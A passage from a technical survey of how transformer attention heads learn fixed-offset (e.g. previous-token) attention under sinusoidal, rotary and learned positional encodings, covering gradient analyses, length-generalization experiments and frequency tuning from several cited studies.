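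| Fast pair | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | −0.42 | −0.99 | −0.65 | 0.28 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Slow pair | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.980 | 0.955 | 0.921 | 0.878 | 0.825 | 0.765 |
| Sum | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.54 | 0.56 | −0.03 | 0.27 | 1.16 | 1.79 | 1.52 |

The fast pair alone clearly separates offset 1 from offsets 0 and 2, but its logit is nearly back at its peak by offset 7, as in the four-token rotary head built earlier. The slow pair doesn't repeat so soon, but its logits at offsets 0 and 2 are only 0.005 below its logit at offset 1. When the two pairs are added, the logit at offset 1 is 0.21 above the next highest, at offset 7. Guaranteeing the target 99 percent of the weight among eight visible tokens then requires multiplying the profile by about 30, compared with about 160 for the fast pair alone and about 1,300 for the slow pair alone.

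Two pairs also fail to single out the target at a large enough offset. At offset 64, the fast pair has made almost exactly ten turns and the slow pair one, so the logit rises back to 1.99.

*Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats the general case using $A$ sine-cosine pairs, with frequencies evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale down to $1/T$ radians per token. A single pair at that lowest frequency would not repeat within $T$ positions, but it would leave neighbouring position vectors only about $1/T$ apart. The margin would be $1-\cos(1/T)$, which is 0.0000005 for $T$ = 1,000. With $A$ pairs, for any two positions, at least one pair turns by an angle between $T^{-1/A}$ and 1 radian, which is large enough to distinguish the positions but too small to wrap around. This keeps the margin above $1/(3T^{2/A})$, or 0.046 for seven pairs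 and $T$ = 1,000. If the number of pairs grows in proportion to $\log T$, the bound never falls below a fixed constant, so the head can shift by one position without very large weights.

### What random starting positions do to the gradient

The matrix $S^k$ is one point in a large space. For a single pair, $M$ has four free numbers, and the logit they produce has the form

$$A\cos\big(\theta(i-j)-\varphi\big) + B\cos\big(\theta(i+j)-\psi\big)$$

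The term with $i-j$ depends only on the offset, but the term with $i+j$ depends on the tokens' absolute positions, as do the terms from entries of $M$ that link different frequencies. With 16 pairs, $M$ has 1,024 entries, while the translation-invariant solutions, whose logits depend only on the offset, have 32 degrees of freedom, a strength and an angle for each pair.

Training on sequences that all start at position 0 does little to favor solutions that depend only on the offset $i-j$. Within any one row of the attention matrix, $i$ is constant, so a term in $i+j$ can have the same effect as a term in $i-j$. Starting each sequence at a random position leaves $i-j$ unchanged but shifts the phase of the $i+j$ term unpredictably, so that term's effects cancel over many sequences.

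The gradient on $M$ makes this exact. It adds up, over all pairs of positions, the push on the logit $s_{ij}$ times the matrix $p_i p_j^\top$. If the random start gives every frequency an independent and uniformly random phase, the average of that matrix is

$$\mathbb E\big[p_i p_j^\top\big] = \tfrac12 S^{\,i-j}$$

As long as the head is translation-invariant, the pushes don't depend on the phases. The average gradient is then a sum of shift matrices, one per offset, each weighted by the total push at that offset. Every block of this sum is a scaled rotation. A head that starts at zero is translation-invariant, and every update keeps it that way.

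If offset 1 receives the upward push, the first gradient step adds the sum-of-cosines profile centred on offset 1 and subtracts copies centred on the competing offsets. The subtraction shrinks slow pairs most, because their shifted copies are nearly identical. In the previous section's two-symbol example, the pushes for token 4 give the fast pair (frequency 1) a profile that peaks at offset 1.06, while the slow pair (frequency 0.1) grows nearly 60 times more slowly. Training on short sequences can therefore sharpen the fast pairs long before the slow ones are strong enough to suppress the fast pairs' repeated peaks at distant offsets. Translation invariance gives every row the same profile but doesn't guarantee that the profile stays low at offsets beyond the training length.

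*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (Musat, Pimentel et al., 2026) proves a version of this confinement for attention-only transformers with any number of layers and heads. Each input sequence is a list of short blocks, such as the pairs "a b" and "c d", followed by an incomplete block for the model to complete. Every block gets its own random phases, as though an unknown amount of irrelevant text separated it from the others, so position is informative only within a block.

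The theorem describes a small set of weight settings and shows that the expected gradient at any point in the set stays inside it. In the first layer, the set allows a head to combine attention to the current token, to that token's usual partner, to the current position, and to positions up to $k-1$ places back, where $k$ is the maximum block length. The set contains no content-position or position-content terms, so a previous-token head that forms inside it has two fewer terms to outweigh. These terms stay at zero because adding half a turn to all the phases reverses the sign of every position vector without changing the distribution of the data, so the expected gradient linking tokens to positions equals its own negative and must be zero.

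These results depend on several idealisations. The gradient is an exact average over all data. Token and position vectors are orthogonal, associated token pairs are interchangeable, and the vectors of rare tokens change with every sequence. Each head has a single trainable query-key matrix, while its value and output matrices stay fixed and write into separate subspaces. The frequencies are all multiples of $2\pi/k$, so the position code repeats every $k$ places, whereas the original encoding uses a wide range of wavelengths. The argument for scaled rotations doesn't need this last assumption, but it is needed for the final step, which reduces the rotations to powers of the one-step shift.

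Musat and colleagues also prove only that training stays in the set once it is there. In their experiments, randomly initialised weights did move toward it. The model had two layers with one head each and saw four pairs of tokens followed by a query. For this model the set has 28 dimensions, and only four grew appreciably in 250 training steps. One is the previous-token direction in the first layer, two more complete the induction head, and the fourth memorises fixed associations between tokens. Keeping only the three induction directions gave an accuracy of 0.75 on in-context queries, against 0.77 for the whole model. Removing the previous-token direction as well reduced it to 0.03.

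The memorising direction grows first and weakens the gradient of the other directions. Once it is strong, the induction head's gradient is multiplied by the share of queries that the model cannot answer from memory. If the model can answer 90 percent of queries from memory, the previous-token head therefore receives a tenth of the gradient it otherwise would. Repeating the relevant pair in a long context, by contrast, multiplies the gradient by the number of repetitions.

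Data symmetry also doesn't determine where the head forms. With three layers, three induction heads can solve the task, two with their previous-token head in the first layer and one with it in the second. Which one formed depended on the initial weights, and some of the boundaries between these outcomes were very sharp.

Practitioners had tried random starting positions years earlier. *CAPE* (Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposed shifting every position in a training sequence by the same random amount, which hides absolute position but preserves the rotation between neighbours. *SHAPE* (Kiyono, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2021) provides the clearest evidence that this changes the solution training selects. It trained translation models on groups of ten sentences, then moved the first sentence to the end of the group and measured how well the model still translated it. With ordinary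 sinusoidal positions, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell by 8.07 points, from 28.81 to 20.74. With a random shift of up to 500 positions during training, it fell by only 1.45 points.

The test used sentences from the training data, so unfamiliar text can't explain the drop. The ordinary model had tied what it learned to particular positions, even though its encoding made a relative solution available. The experiment tested whole models and didn't isolate any fixed-offset head. A shift of 500 positions is also far too small to produce the random phases in the theory, since it turns the slowest pair by only about 0.05 radians.

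### Random codes and named positions

*Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which the query names $q$ of $T$ positions and the model must output the average of the tokens there. The model is a single attention layer whose weights all start at zero. With one-hot position codes, gradient descent keeps the position-position matrix proportional to the identity matrix with its average entry subtracted from every entry, and only the scale $C$ grows. Each named position then receives the weight $1/(q+(T-q)e^{-C})$, which approaches the ideal $1/q$ as $C$ grows. The number of steps needed to bring the loss below $\varepsilon$ grows at most about as fast as $T^2/\varepsilon$.

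A second theorem covers random, nearly orthogonal codes, whose dimension grows only with $q\log T$. When the gradient is averaged over freshly drawn codes, the matrix stays an exact multiple of the identity. In an experiment with 200 tokens and three named positions, models trained with new codes at each step also solved sequences of 250 to 400 tokens. Models with one fixed set of codes never reached zero error on the longer sequences.

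The identity matrix is enough here because the query already contains the codes of the positions to retrieve, so the head only has to match equal codes. A fixed-offset head starts with the code of its own position and must map it to the code of an earlier position. If training keeps replacing the codes with unrelated random ones, no fixed matrix can do this for the head to learn. Randomizing the phases of sinusoidal codes hides absolute position, but the same matrix $S$ still maps each code to the earlier one.

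### Fitting at length 20 and testing further out

Without random starts, a sinusoidal head can satisfy every training example and still fail on longer sequences. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, measure this with a head whose logits depend only on position. They fit its query-key matrix to the desired pattern at length 20, using 400 steps of the Adam optimizer with slight weight decay, then apply the same matrix to a longer sequence. The transfer score is the share of new rows in which the target position has strictly the highest logit. The results for the old rows don't change, because the causal mask hides later positions from them.

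Han and colleagues' Proposition 3 states that a sinusoidal head can represent any fixed offset at every length. If the frequencies have no common period, the cosines all equal 1 only at the target offset, so the profile has a single highest point. They checked offsets up to about 50,000 tokens and found that the encoding still works when the offset exceeds the wavelength of the slowest pair, which is about 35,000 tokens with the 16 frequencies used here.

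The proposition guarantees only that the target has the highest logit, and the margin can be very small. Any finite sum of cosines returns arbitrarily close to its peak at some distant offsets; the two-pair profile, for example, comes close at offset 64. No fixed scale of the logits therefore keeps attention sharp at every sequence length.

The fit at length 20 doesn't find this solution. For the previous-token pattern, the transfer score is 0.50 at length 40, 0.45 at length 60 and 0.34 at length 128. A row's logits don't change when the sequence grows, so these scores imply that the head gets 10 of the first 20 new rows right, 8 of the next 20, and about 19 of the remaining 68.

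A sequence of 20 tokens has 210 visible pairs of positions, and the matrix has 1,024 entries, so the training rows leave most of the matrix undetermined and the failure is unsurprising. Adding frequencies makes this worse, even though every solution available with fewer frequencies remains available. The score at length 60 is 0.47 with 8 frequencies and zero with 32. Changing the spacing of the frequencies also affects the score, which falls to 0.17 when their base is changed from 10,000 to 1,000 and to 0.15 when it is changed to 100,000.

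Rotary encoding allows only the translation-invariant part of this space, and the fit then scores 1.00 with 8, 16 or 32 pairs. A sinusoidal head can produce any positional profile that a rotary head with the same frequencies can, so the difference in score comes from which solution the fit selects.

Han and colleagues then trained 525 small transformers on sequences of 10 to 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 12, and tested each at five lengths from 30 to 80, which gave 2,625 measurements. They used five encodings (learned absolute, sinusoidal, rotary, ALiBi and NoPE), three model sizes and five random seeds. In four of the seven tasks, the model must output the token 1, 2, 3 or 5 places back. The other three are attending to the first token, copying and reversing. In copying and reversing, the required offset changes with the length or the row.

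Only 15 of the 35 combinations of encoding and task reached a training accuracy above 0.8 in the one-layer, one-head models. These were the four fixed offsets and the first-token task, each under learned, sinusoidal and rotary encoding. No one-head model learned copying or reversing, and none with ALiBi or NoPE learned any of the tasks. ALiBi's linear penalty cannot produce a peak at offset 1. The sinusoidal models learned all four offsets at the training lengths, so their difficulty begins only at longer lengths.

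Six of the 35 combinations kept an average accuracy of at least 50 percent on the new rows: rotary encoding on the four fixed offsets, and learned and sinusoidal encoding on the first token. The transfer score perfectly separates these six from the other 29. At length 60, the sinusoidal models were 22 percent accurate on the token three places back and 87 percent accurate on the first token. At length 80, they were at least 97 percent accurate on both of the fixed interior positions tested.

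Sinusoidal encodings were designed to make relative attention easy, but the trained heads transferred absolute positions instead. This is probably because the slowest sine-cosine pairs barely rotate over 80 tokens. They can serve as a constant in the query, so the key only needs to produce a peak at one trained position. Attending to the previous token requires the query and key to rotate together, and many other solutions can produce nearly the same pattern over 20 positions.

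The score is a better indicator of whether a head transfers than of how well it transfers. On the previous-token task at length 40, the trained sinusoidal models reached an accuracy of 0.14, little better than guessing among 12 tokens, although the fitted head gets half the new rows right. Among the four sinusoidal offset tasks, a higher score was not associated with higher accuracy.

Han and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem certifies the fitted matrix, and that a trained transformer may settle on a different one. The score also depends on the fitting rule. Its rank correlation with accuracy is 0.91 for the rule they chose and 0.56 for the smallest matrix that reproduces the pattern. A simple rule of thumb, that relative encodings transfer relative targets and absolute encodings transfer absolute ones, predicts the results about as well as the score. One rotary model with slowed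 frequencies reached 0.88 accuracy at length 60 despite a score of zero, and they have no explanation for this.

The theory leaves out token content and deeper models, both of which can provide other ways to reach the target. With two layers and four heads per layer, ALiBi models solved the previous-token task at length 60 despite their score of zero. The deeper sinusoidal models did not improve in the same way. Their accuracy on the token three places back was 0.11, half that of the one-head models. All of these sequences start from the same position, so the grid doesn't measure how much a sinusoidal head would gain from random starts.

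## Rotary encodings: how training tunes a head to one offset

Position enters a rotary logit only through the offset, which is why rotary encoding passed the length-20 test that sinusoidal encoding failed. The logit is $\sum_r A_r\cos(\theta_r(i-j)-\varphi_r)$, where the strength $A_r$ and phase $\varphi_r$ of each dimension pair normally vary from token to token. To attend to one offset whatever the tokens are, a head has to keep the strengths and phases nearly constant, with the phases set so that the cosines peak together at that offset.

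### One query and one key for all tokens

The simplest way for a rotary head to attend to one offset is to give all tokens nearly the same query and nearly the same key before rotation, as in the four-token head. With phases $\varphi_r = k\theta_r$, the offset profile peaks at offset $k$. Changing $k$ moves the profile without changing its shape, so a rotary head can represent offset 7 as easily as offset 1.

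Rotary encoding doesn't generally favor nearby tokens either. Su and colleagues justified their design partly by arguing that logits decay with distance, but this holds only in special cases, such as when the query and key already point the same way. Barbero and colleagues prove that for random Gaussian queries and keys, the expected logit is zero at every offset. A head's preference for one offset therefore has to come from training.

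The frequencies affect how sharp the peak can be. For example, a head might have 32 pairs of strength 1 and the standard frequencies, which run from 1 radian per token down to about 1/7,500. Its logit at the target offset is then 32, and the table shows how far the logit drops from that peak at three distances from the target.

| | 1 token away | 2 tokens away | 44 tokens away |
|---|---|---|---|
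| Drop from the 4 fastest pairs | 0.97 | 3.25 | 1.13 |
| Drop from the other 28 pairs | 0.11 | 0.45 | 11.72 |
| Total drop | 1.08 | 3.70 | 12.85 |

The four fastest pairs supply 90 percent of the margin over the neighbouring tokens. At a distance of 44, the slower pairs supply most of the margin. The fast pairs help little there, partly because the fastest has made almost exactly seven turns and is back at its peak. A head that needs to separate the previous token from its neighbours gains most by putting its strength into the fast pairs.

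### Positional heads in trained models

Barbero and colleagues found this pattern in Gemma 7B. Most of the length of its queries and keys is in the slow pairs, but a few heads rely mainly on the fastest pairs, and these heads attend by position. Of the 16 heads in the first layer, head 5 makes each token attend to itself, and head 8 is the previous-token head mentioned at the start. A head in the last layer also makes each token attend to itself, and Llama 3.1 8B has a similar head.

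To test whether these heads resemble the theoretical construction, Barbero and colleagues compared each logit with the largest value it could have, given the lengths of the query and key. A logit reaches this maximum only if every rotated pair lines up exactly. In the first-layer head with offset 0, the logits are mostly 70 to 80 percent of the maximum. In the previous-token head, they are only 18 to 45 percent of it over the seven tokens measured. The researchers expected a larger gap there, since the head has to learn a different angle for each pair instead of making queries and keys equal. Even so, the previous token's logit is 10.6 to 30.1 higher than the attending token's own.

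A broader survey comes from Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*. A fixed offset appears as a diagonal line in a table of attention weights, so they call a head slash-dominant at offset $k$ if

$$\mathbb E\left[\frac{1}{N-k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{N} a_{i,i-k}\right] \ge \kappa$$

The left side is the average weight from each token to the token $k$ places back, over prompts of length $N$. Cheng and colleagues used 500 prompts of 6,000 tokens and a threshold κ of 0.1. They left out the first four positions, which tend to get unusually large weights.

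All three models examined (Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) have slash-dominant heads at every offset from 0 to 4. But a head needs an average weight of only 0.1 at an offset to count, which is a low threshold for fixed-offset attention. In Gemma, a single first-layer head meets it at offsets 2, 3 and 4, with average weights of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10. Only offsets 0 and 1 receive more than half of any head's attention. Rotary encoding can represent the other offsets equally well, so heads probably attend to them less strongly because doing so is less useful for predicting text.

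The next table shows some of the strongest heads at offset 1. For the second column, Cheng and colleagues replaced the text with tokens drawn uniformly at random from the vocabulary. For the last two columns, they used ordinary text but stopped rotating about a tenth of the pairs, chosen from either the fastest or the slowest third.

| Head (layers and heads counted from 0) | Text | Random tokens | Some fast pairs stopped | Some slow pairs stopped |
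|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 0, head 7 | 0.904 | 0.999 | 0.043 | 0.902 |
| Llama 3, layer 0, head 2 | 0.560 | 0.656 | 0.114 | 0.557 |
| Llama 3, layer 14, head 26 | 0.516 | 0.701 | 0.077 | 0.515 |
| Qwen2.5, layer 21, head 15 | 0.699 | 0.840 | 0.114 | 0.693 |
| Qwen2.5, layer 0, head 6 | 0.655 | 0.572 | 0.120 | 0.647 |

The Gemma head is almost certainly the one Barbero and colleagues found, since their numbering starts at 1. Most of these heads attend to the previous token more reliably in random text than in real text, so the pattern does not depend on what the tokens mean. Real text seems to weaken it, presumably because token content still affects the logits. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pattern is intrinsic to the architecture, but the test only shows that it is a stable property of the trained weights.

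Stopping fast pairs destroys the pattern in all five heads, while stopping slow pairs barely changes it. The evidence is less clear in two later-layer Gemma heads at offset 1, where stopping pairs from any third of the range lowers the weight from 0.364 to 0.282 in one head and from 0.333 to 0.274 in the other.

Models use the fastest pairs heavily but can perform about as well without rotating them. Barbero and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter Gemma models from scratch with the rotation removed from the fastest quarter of the pairs. On Wikipedia, this gave a perplexity (a measure of prediction error, where lower is better) of 4.459, against 4.463 for ordinary rotary encoding and 4.859 for no rotation at all. On a second dataset of instructions, it was slightly worse than ordinary rotary encoding, at 6.468 against 6.443.

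The fastest remaining pair in that model turns by about 0.1 radian per token, so its contribution to the logit is only 0.5 percent lower one token away from its peak. The model may have compensated with very large logits, or by combining several layers as GPT-2 small does. The published scores are for whole models, so we can't tell from them whether it still had previous-token heads.

### Where the shared direction comes from

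Cheng and colleagues measured the similarity of different tokens' queries as the share of the queries' total squared length that lies along a single direction. A share of 1 would mean every query is a multiple of the same vector. In the slash-dominant heads of each model, the average share exceeds 0.9 for the queries, the keys or both. The share is only about 0.2 to 0.3 for the token vectors entering the heads in the first table of strongest heads. The heads' matrices must therefore remove most of the differences between tokens.

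If all keys are the same, the identity of the attended token can't affect the logit, but varying queries can still put the peak at different offsets in different rows. If only the queries are the same, some tokens can attract more attention than others at the same offset. In one Qwen2.5 previous-token head (layer 13, head 13), the share is 0.95 for the queries but 0.70 for the keys, so content still has some influence.

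In the first layers of Gemma and Llama 3, the shared direction comes from the token embeddings, which lie roughly on a cone. They point in different directions but have a similar component along the cone's axis, and the query and key matrices amplify that component. Across the vocabulary, the component's standard deviation is 4 to 8 percent of its mean in the Gemma heads tested and 8 to 34 percent in those of Llama 3. For the component along a random direction, it is about 950 percent of the mean in Gemma and 1,300 percent in Llama 3.

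Qwen2.5 can make keys nearly constant more directly, because its queries and keys include a bias, a trainable vector that is the same for every token. In two of its first-layer heads, the key bias has a length of 467, while the part of the key that depends on the token has an average length of 7. Nearly all of the key in these heads is therefore constant, regardless of how the embeddings are arranged.

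### A training theorem for the previous-token head

To show how gradient descent could produce such a head, Cheng and colleagues analyse a two-layer transformer with one head per layer. Each prompt is a list of inputs and labels, $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, \dots$, followed by a question $x_q$. Every input is drawn uniformly from $K$ orthogonal vectors, and its label is its dot product with a hidden vector $w$ that changes from prompt to prompt. The model must predict the label of $x_q$, which it can do by finding an earlier copy of the same input and outputting the label that follows.

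This requires the two steps of an induction head. The first layer copies each input to the label after it, and the second layer attends to labels whose copied input matches the question.

The set-up builds in the shared direction by giving every token vector the same part $c$, alongside a separate part for content. The first layer computes its queries and keys from $c$ alone, so from the start of training its logits depend only on the offset. The trainable query matrix starts at zero, which makes attention initially uniform. Because the keys are fixed and nonzero, the query matrix receives a gradient immediately and avoids the slow start that comes from multiplying two small trainable matrices.

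Let $G_k$ be the total push on the logits at offset $k$, added up over all positions. After one gradient step with learning rate η, the logit at offset $m$ has changed by

$$\Delta b_m = \eta\sum_k G_k \sum_r \cos\big(\theta_r(m-k)\big)$$

As with sinusoidal encoding, a push at one offset also affects the others. The theorem's main assumption is that the inner sum is close to a pulse. It equals $C_1 + C_2$ when $m = k$ and $C_2$ otherwise, with an error of at most $LC_1/N$, where $L$ is a constant and $N$ is the prompt length. The $C_2$ part raises all logits equally, so it has no effect on attention. This leaves $\eta C_1 G_m$, so the head learns like the earlier model with one shared parameter per offset.

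A second assumption is that the slow pairs, which carry the content, turn by no more than about $1/N^2$ radian per token, so that distance hardly affects the second layer's comparison of inputs.

Training has two stages. In stage 1, the second layer stays fixed at a setting that already gives more attention to tokens whose first-layer output matches the question. This makes copying an input to its label useful from the first step, much as the small positive $\beta_0$ did for Nichani and colleagues. The first layer then goes through three phases:

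- **Leaving uniform attention.** The previous token has a weight of about $1/i$ at position $i$. Its logit gains on every other logit by at least a constant times $\eta C_1/(KN)$ per step. The phase takes at most about $KN\log N/(\eta C_1)$ steps.
- **Rapid growth.** The previous token now has a fixed fraction of the attention, and its logit gains at least a constant times $\eta C_1/K^2$ per step. This is much faster, because the theorem takes $N$ to be far larger than any relevant power of $K$.
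- **Convergence.** The logit keeps rising but more slowly as the softmax saturates. Bringing the remaining attention on other tokens down to $\varepsilon_1$ takes at most about $K\log(1/(K\varepsilon_1))/(\varepsilon_1\eta C_1)$ steps.

The theorem takes $\varepsilon_1$ to be at most of order $1/\sqrt N$. At that order, the first phase, in which the head leaves uniform attention, accounts for most of the bound. For $N$ = 10,000, and omitting $K$ from the logarithm, the bound for this phase is 200 times the bound for convergence.

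All positions share the same offset logits, so every token in the prompt ends up attending to its predecessor, although the task requires this only at the labels.

In stage 2, the first layer stays fixed and the second learns to match features more sharply. Reaching a loss of $\varepsilon_2$ takes at most about $K^2\log K/\eta_2 + K\log(K\varepsilon_2^{-1/2})/(\eta_2\varepsilon_2)$ steps. The final error is at least of order $\varepsilon_1$, since the matching depends on the copies made by the first layer. The training procedure sets the order of learning, position first and content second, so the theorem doesn't predict it. Cheng and colleagues chose this order because layers tended to converge at different times in earlier experiments.

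The bound for stage 1 grows roughly as $N\log N$, compared with $T^2\log T$ for separate absolute positions, though the two bounds are for different tasks and second layers. Cheng and colleagues add that the same argument works for other offsets if each label comes $k$ places after its input.

The pulse condition, however, is very hard to meet. A table of logits made from $n$ cosines has rank at most $2n$, because each cosine of a difference splits into two products. A pulse over $N$ positions is, apart from the constant, a multiple of the $N \times N$ identity matrix, which has rank $N$. With the theorem's error tolerance, the table can approximate the pulse only if $N \le 2n + 1 + L^2$. But the theorem also assumes that $N is much larger than the number of dimensions, so with $L$ fixed, the two conditions can't both hold for long prompts.

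The analysis is therefore better read as a description of the ideal case, in which each offset has its own parameter, than as a guarantee for a practical head with 32 to 128 pairs. Cheng and colleagues show that the most active frequencies in the three language models add up to a profile with a similar sharp peak. But in the 32-pair example above, an update that raises the target's score by 32 also raises its neighbours' scores by 30.9. The target's margin over its neighbours therefore grows by only 1.08, compared with nearly 32 in the ideal case, and much of the learning then consists of strengthening the fast pairs relative to the slow ones.

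### Learning the frequencies

So far the frequencies have been fixed, and training could change only the strengths and phases. *LeRoPE* (Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) makes the frequencies trainable. It multiplies each standard frequency by $e^{\alpha_r}$, where $\alpha_r$ starts at zero, so the model begins as an ordinary rotary transformer. All heads and layers share the same multipliers, which adds only 32 parameters.

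If $P_{ij}$ is the push on the logit between tokens $i$ and $j$, gradient descent changes a frequency in proportion to

$$-\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\,(i-j)\,A_r\sin\big(\theta_r(i-j)-\varphi_r\big)$$

The factor $i-j$ gives distant tokens more influence on the frequency, since a small change in frequency adds up over many tokens. The sine is zero wherever the cosine peaks, so once a pair is tuned to an offset, only the competing tokens affect its frequency, not the target.

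In the single-pair head from the four-token example, competitors can change the frequency in opposite directions. The head turns by 1 radian per token and peaks at offset 1. A unit of downward push at offset 2 raises the frequency by 1.68 times the pair's strength, because a faster turn separates neighbouring tokens better. The same push at offset 7 lowers it by 1.96 times the strength, because a slower turn moves the next peak to a larger offset. At offset 0, the push does not change the frequency.

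Summed over a whole model, these contributions give a gradient that is the slope of a curve. Karypis and colleagues show that this curve is the Fourier transform of the training signal, grouped by offset and weighted by the pair's strength and phase. Training moves the frequency toward a nearby minimum of the curve. They also plotted each offset's contribution and found that most cancel out.

They trained models with 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Learned frequencies improved prediction at every size. At 608 million parameters, perplexity fell from 13.88 to 13.81. At the largest size, ordinary rotary encoding would need 3.4 percent more computation to perform as well. The gain is small but not due to chance, since at 217 million parameters the worst of three runs with learned frequencies beat the best of three without them.

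The learned frequencies were similar across model sizes and random seeds. The fastest pairs rotated only slightly faster than standard, the middle pairs slowed down, and the slowest almost stopped. With longer training sequences, the slowing began at lower frequencies.

Training changed the fast end of the frequency range very little, which is the result most relevant to previous-token heads. The usual starting frequency of 1 radian per token seems to be close to the value training would reach anyway, at least when all heads have to share it. Sharing frequencies worked best, even though giving each head or layer its own would let it adapt them to its own offset.

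The largest change was among the slowest-rotating pairs, where one pair contributed much more to the logits than any other, and its contribution depended almost entirely on distance. Its wavelength was about 2.2 times the training length in models trained on 2,048, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens. The pair therefore completes less than half a turn within the training length, so it can lower the logits steadily with distance, much as ALiBi does. At a training length of 2,048 tokens, it turns by only 0.0014 radian per token, far too little to separate the previous token from its neighbours. Models with fixed frequencies spread their positional contributions over several weaker pairs.

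Karypis and colleagues also trained a 217-million-parameter model from scratch with the frequencies frozen at values learned in another run. This gave 64 percent of the improvement, so most of the benefit comes from having better frequencies, and the rest from letting them change along with the other weights. Stopping the rotation of the slowest quarter of the pairs, as Barbero and colleagues had proposed, gave only 10 percent.

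### How far the lookup works

In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) study the limits of fixed-offset attention in a transformer that has fixed numerical precision and must use the same weights for inputs of any length. They treat attention to the token $k$ places back as a logical operation that is true at a position if a given property holds $k$ positions earlier.

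With limited precision, a softmax can perform this operation exactly. If the target's logit is far enough above the others, their exponentials round to zero and the target receives all the attention. Jerad and colleagues find that ordinary rotary encoding can simulate the operation only up to a bounded length, which depends on the precision, because the gap between the logits is no longer large enough at longer lengths.

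A single pair turning by 1 radian per token makes the limit concrete. In the standard 16-bit format, an exponential rounds to zero once the gap reaches about 17.3. For a head with offset 1, the required peak logit depends on how many offsets compete:

| Furthest visible offset | Closest competitor | Its logit, relative to a peak of 1 | Peak logit needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Offsets 0 and 2 | 0.54 | 38 |
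| 7 | Offset 7 | 0.96 | 435 |
| 45 | Offset 45 | 0.9998 | 110,000 |

The largest number in this format is 65,504, so the exact lookup becomes impossible once offset 45 is visible. If the head instead spreads its strength equally over 32 pairs, the logit at offset 45 is much further below the peak, and a peak logit of about 510 is enough to make the weights on both offset 45 and the neighbours exactly zero. As with sinusoidal encoding, more frequencies postpone near-repeats but can't prevent them indefinitely. In practice, though, a head doesn't need the other weights to be exactly zero.

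For offsets from 500 to 5,000, Cheng and colleagues lowered their survey's threshold to 0.001, about five times what uniform attention over 5,000 tokens would give. One first-layer head in Llama 3 passes this threshold at 46 different offsets, in clusters such as 563 to 566 and 849 to 853. Near-repeats may also explain this pattern, which looks more like the side peaks of a sum of cosines than like a head tuned to a distant token.

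One can also choose frequencies that make the rotations repeat exactly. A pair that makes one eighth of a turn per token gives offsets 1 and 9 the same logit, so no increase in strength can separate them. Jerad and colleagues show that transformers with such periodic rotations can keep track of position modulo a fixed number, for example whether it is odd or even. In their experiments, models with suitable periodic rotations recognised strings of even length well beyond the training length. Ordinary rotary encoding did not generalise on this task at any of the seven frequency ranges they tried.

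They also compared ordinary rotary encoding with NoPE on tasks that require looking back, measuring the greatest string length at which a model still made no errors. The model only has to look one place back from the end marker to decide whether a string ends with "a", and rotary encoding did better than NoPE on this task for six of the seven frequency ranges. It did worse for all seven when the task was to decide whether a string starts with "a", which requires finding a token whose offset grows with the length of the string.

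It also did worse for all seven at detecting "ab" anywhere in the string. A previous-token head can find the pair locally, but the model then has to carry that result to the end of the string, however far away that is. Jerad and colleagues suggest that the preference for local offsets helps with the first step but interferes with the second.

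## Rotary and learned positions compared on one retrieval task

The rotary heads in the last section come from models of different sizes, trained on different data, so they don't isolate the effect of the encoding. To isolate it, *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (Singh, Mishra and Raut, 2026) compares the same small attention head trained on the same task, once with rotary encoding and once with learned absolute vectors.

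Each sequence has $L$ tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from 20 symbols, and the model must output the symbol $K$ places before the last token. Because the tokens are independent, an attention head can find the target only by its position. The model is one head of width 64 with no feed-forward layer. Training takes 4,000 Adam steps on batches of 256 sequences, with $L$ from 8 to 16.

With $K$ = 1, both models reach an accuracy of 1.00 within the training lengths, which go up to 16. At length 48, three times the longest training sequence, the rotary model still scores 0.83. The learned-position model falls to about 0.07 at the first test length beyond 16 and stays there, close to the 0.05 expected from guessing. The same gap appears for $K$ = 2 and 3.

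Singh and colleagues repeated the comparison in a more ordinary transformer, with two layers, four heads per layer and feed-forward layers. At every position, the model had to output the token three places back. At length 48 the rotary model scored 1.00 and the learned-position model 0.37. The learned-position model's score is low because it remained accurate at the 16 positions used in training but fell to chance level (one in twenty) at the other 32.

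### Position vectors that training never reaches

With positions counted from 0, a 16-token sequence uses the vectors $p_0$ to $p_{15}$. No training sequence has a position 16, so the loss does not depend on $p_{16}$, and the gradient on that vector is zero at every step. The vector stays at its random starting value, or shrinks if training includes weight decay, which pulls all parameters toward zero. At length 20 with $K$ = 1, the head has to match $p_{19}$ with $p_{18}$, neither of which was learned.

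With $K$ = 2 and no weight decay, the trained vectors end with an average length of 8.18 and the untrained ones with 8.08. With weak weight decay, the averages are 3.83 and 0.20. Accuracy beyond length 16 is between 0.08 and 0.10 in both cases, so the size of the untrained vectors makes no difference to accuracy there.

At these lengths the head attends most to a fixed position inside the training range. Without weight decay, this position varies from run to run and averages about 7. With the strongest decay, it averages 12.7, close to the target's position of 13 in the longest training sequences.

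Singh and colleagues tried three repairs after training: stretching the table of position vectors by interpolation, reusing the last trained vector for all later positions, and rescaling the position numbers. None helped, and accuracy stayed at 0.05 or 0.06. Rescaling fails because it also rescales the offset. If 48 positions have to fit into the range of 16, two places back becomes two thirds of a place. They note from earlier work that drawing random position numbers from a larger range during training does help, because the later vectors then receive gradients too.

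Han and colleagues prove a version of this failure for a single head whose untrained position vectors are random. If the highest logit falls on one of the new positions before the attending token, it is equally likely to fall on any of them. They simulated a head with 20 trained positions on a sequence of 30, which left nine new positions before the attending token. When the highest logit fell on one of these nine, it was the right one 11.5 percent of the time. The highest logit usually fell outside the nine, so the overall success rate was 3.4 percent.

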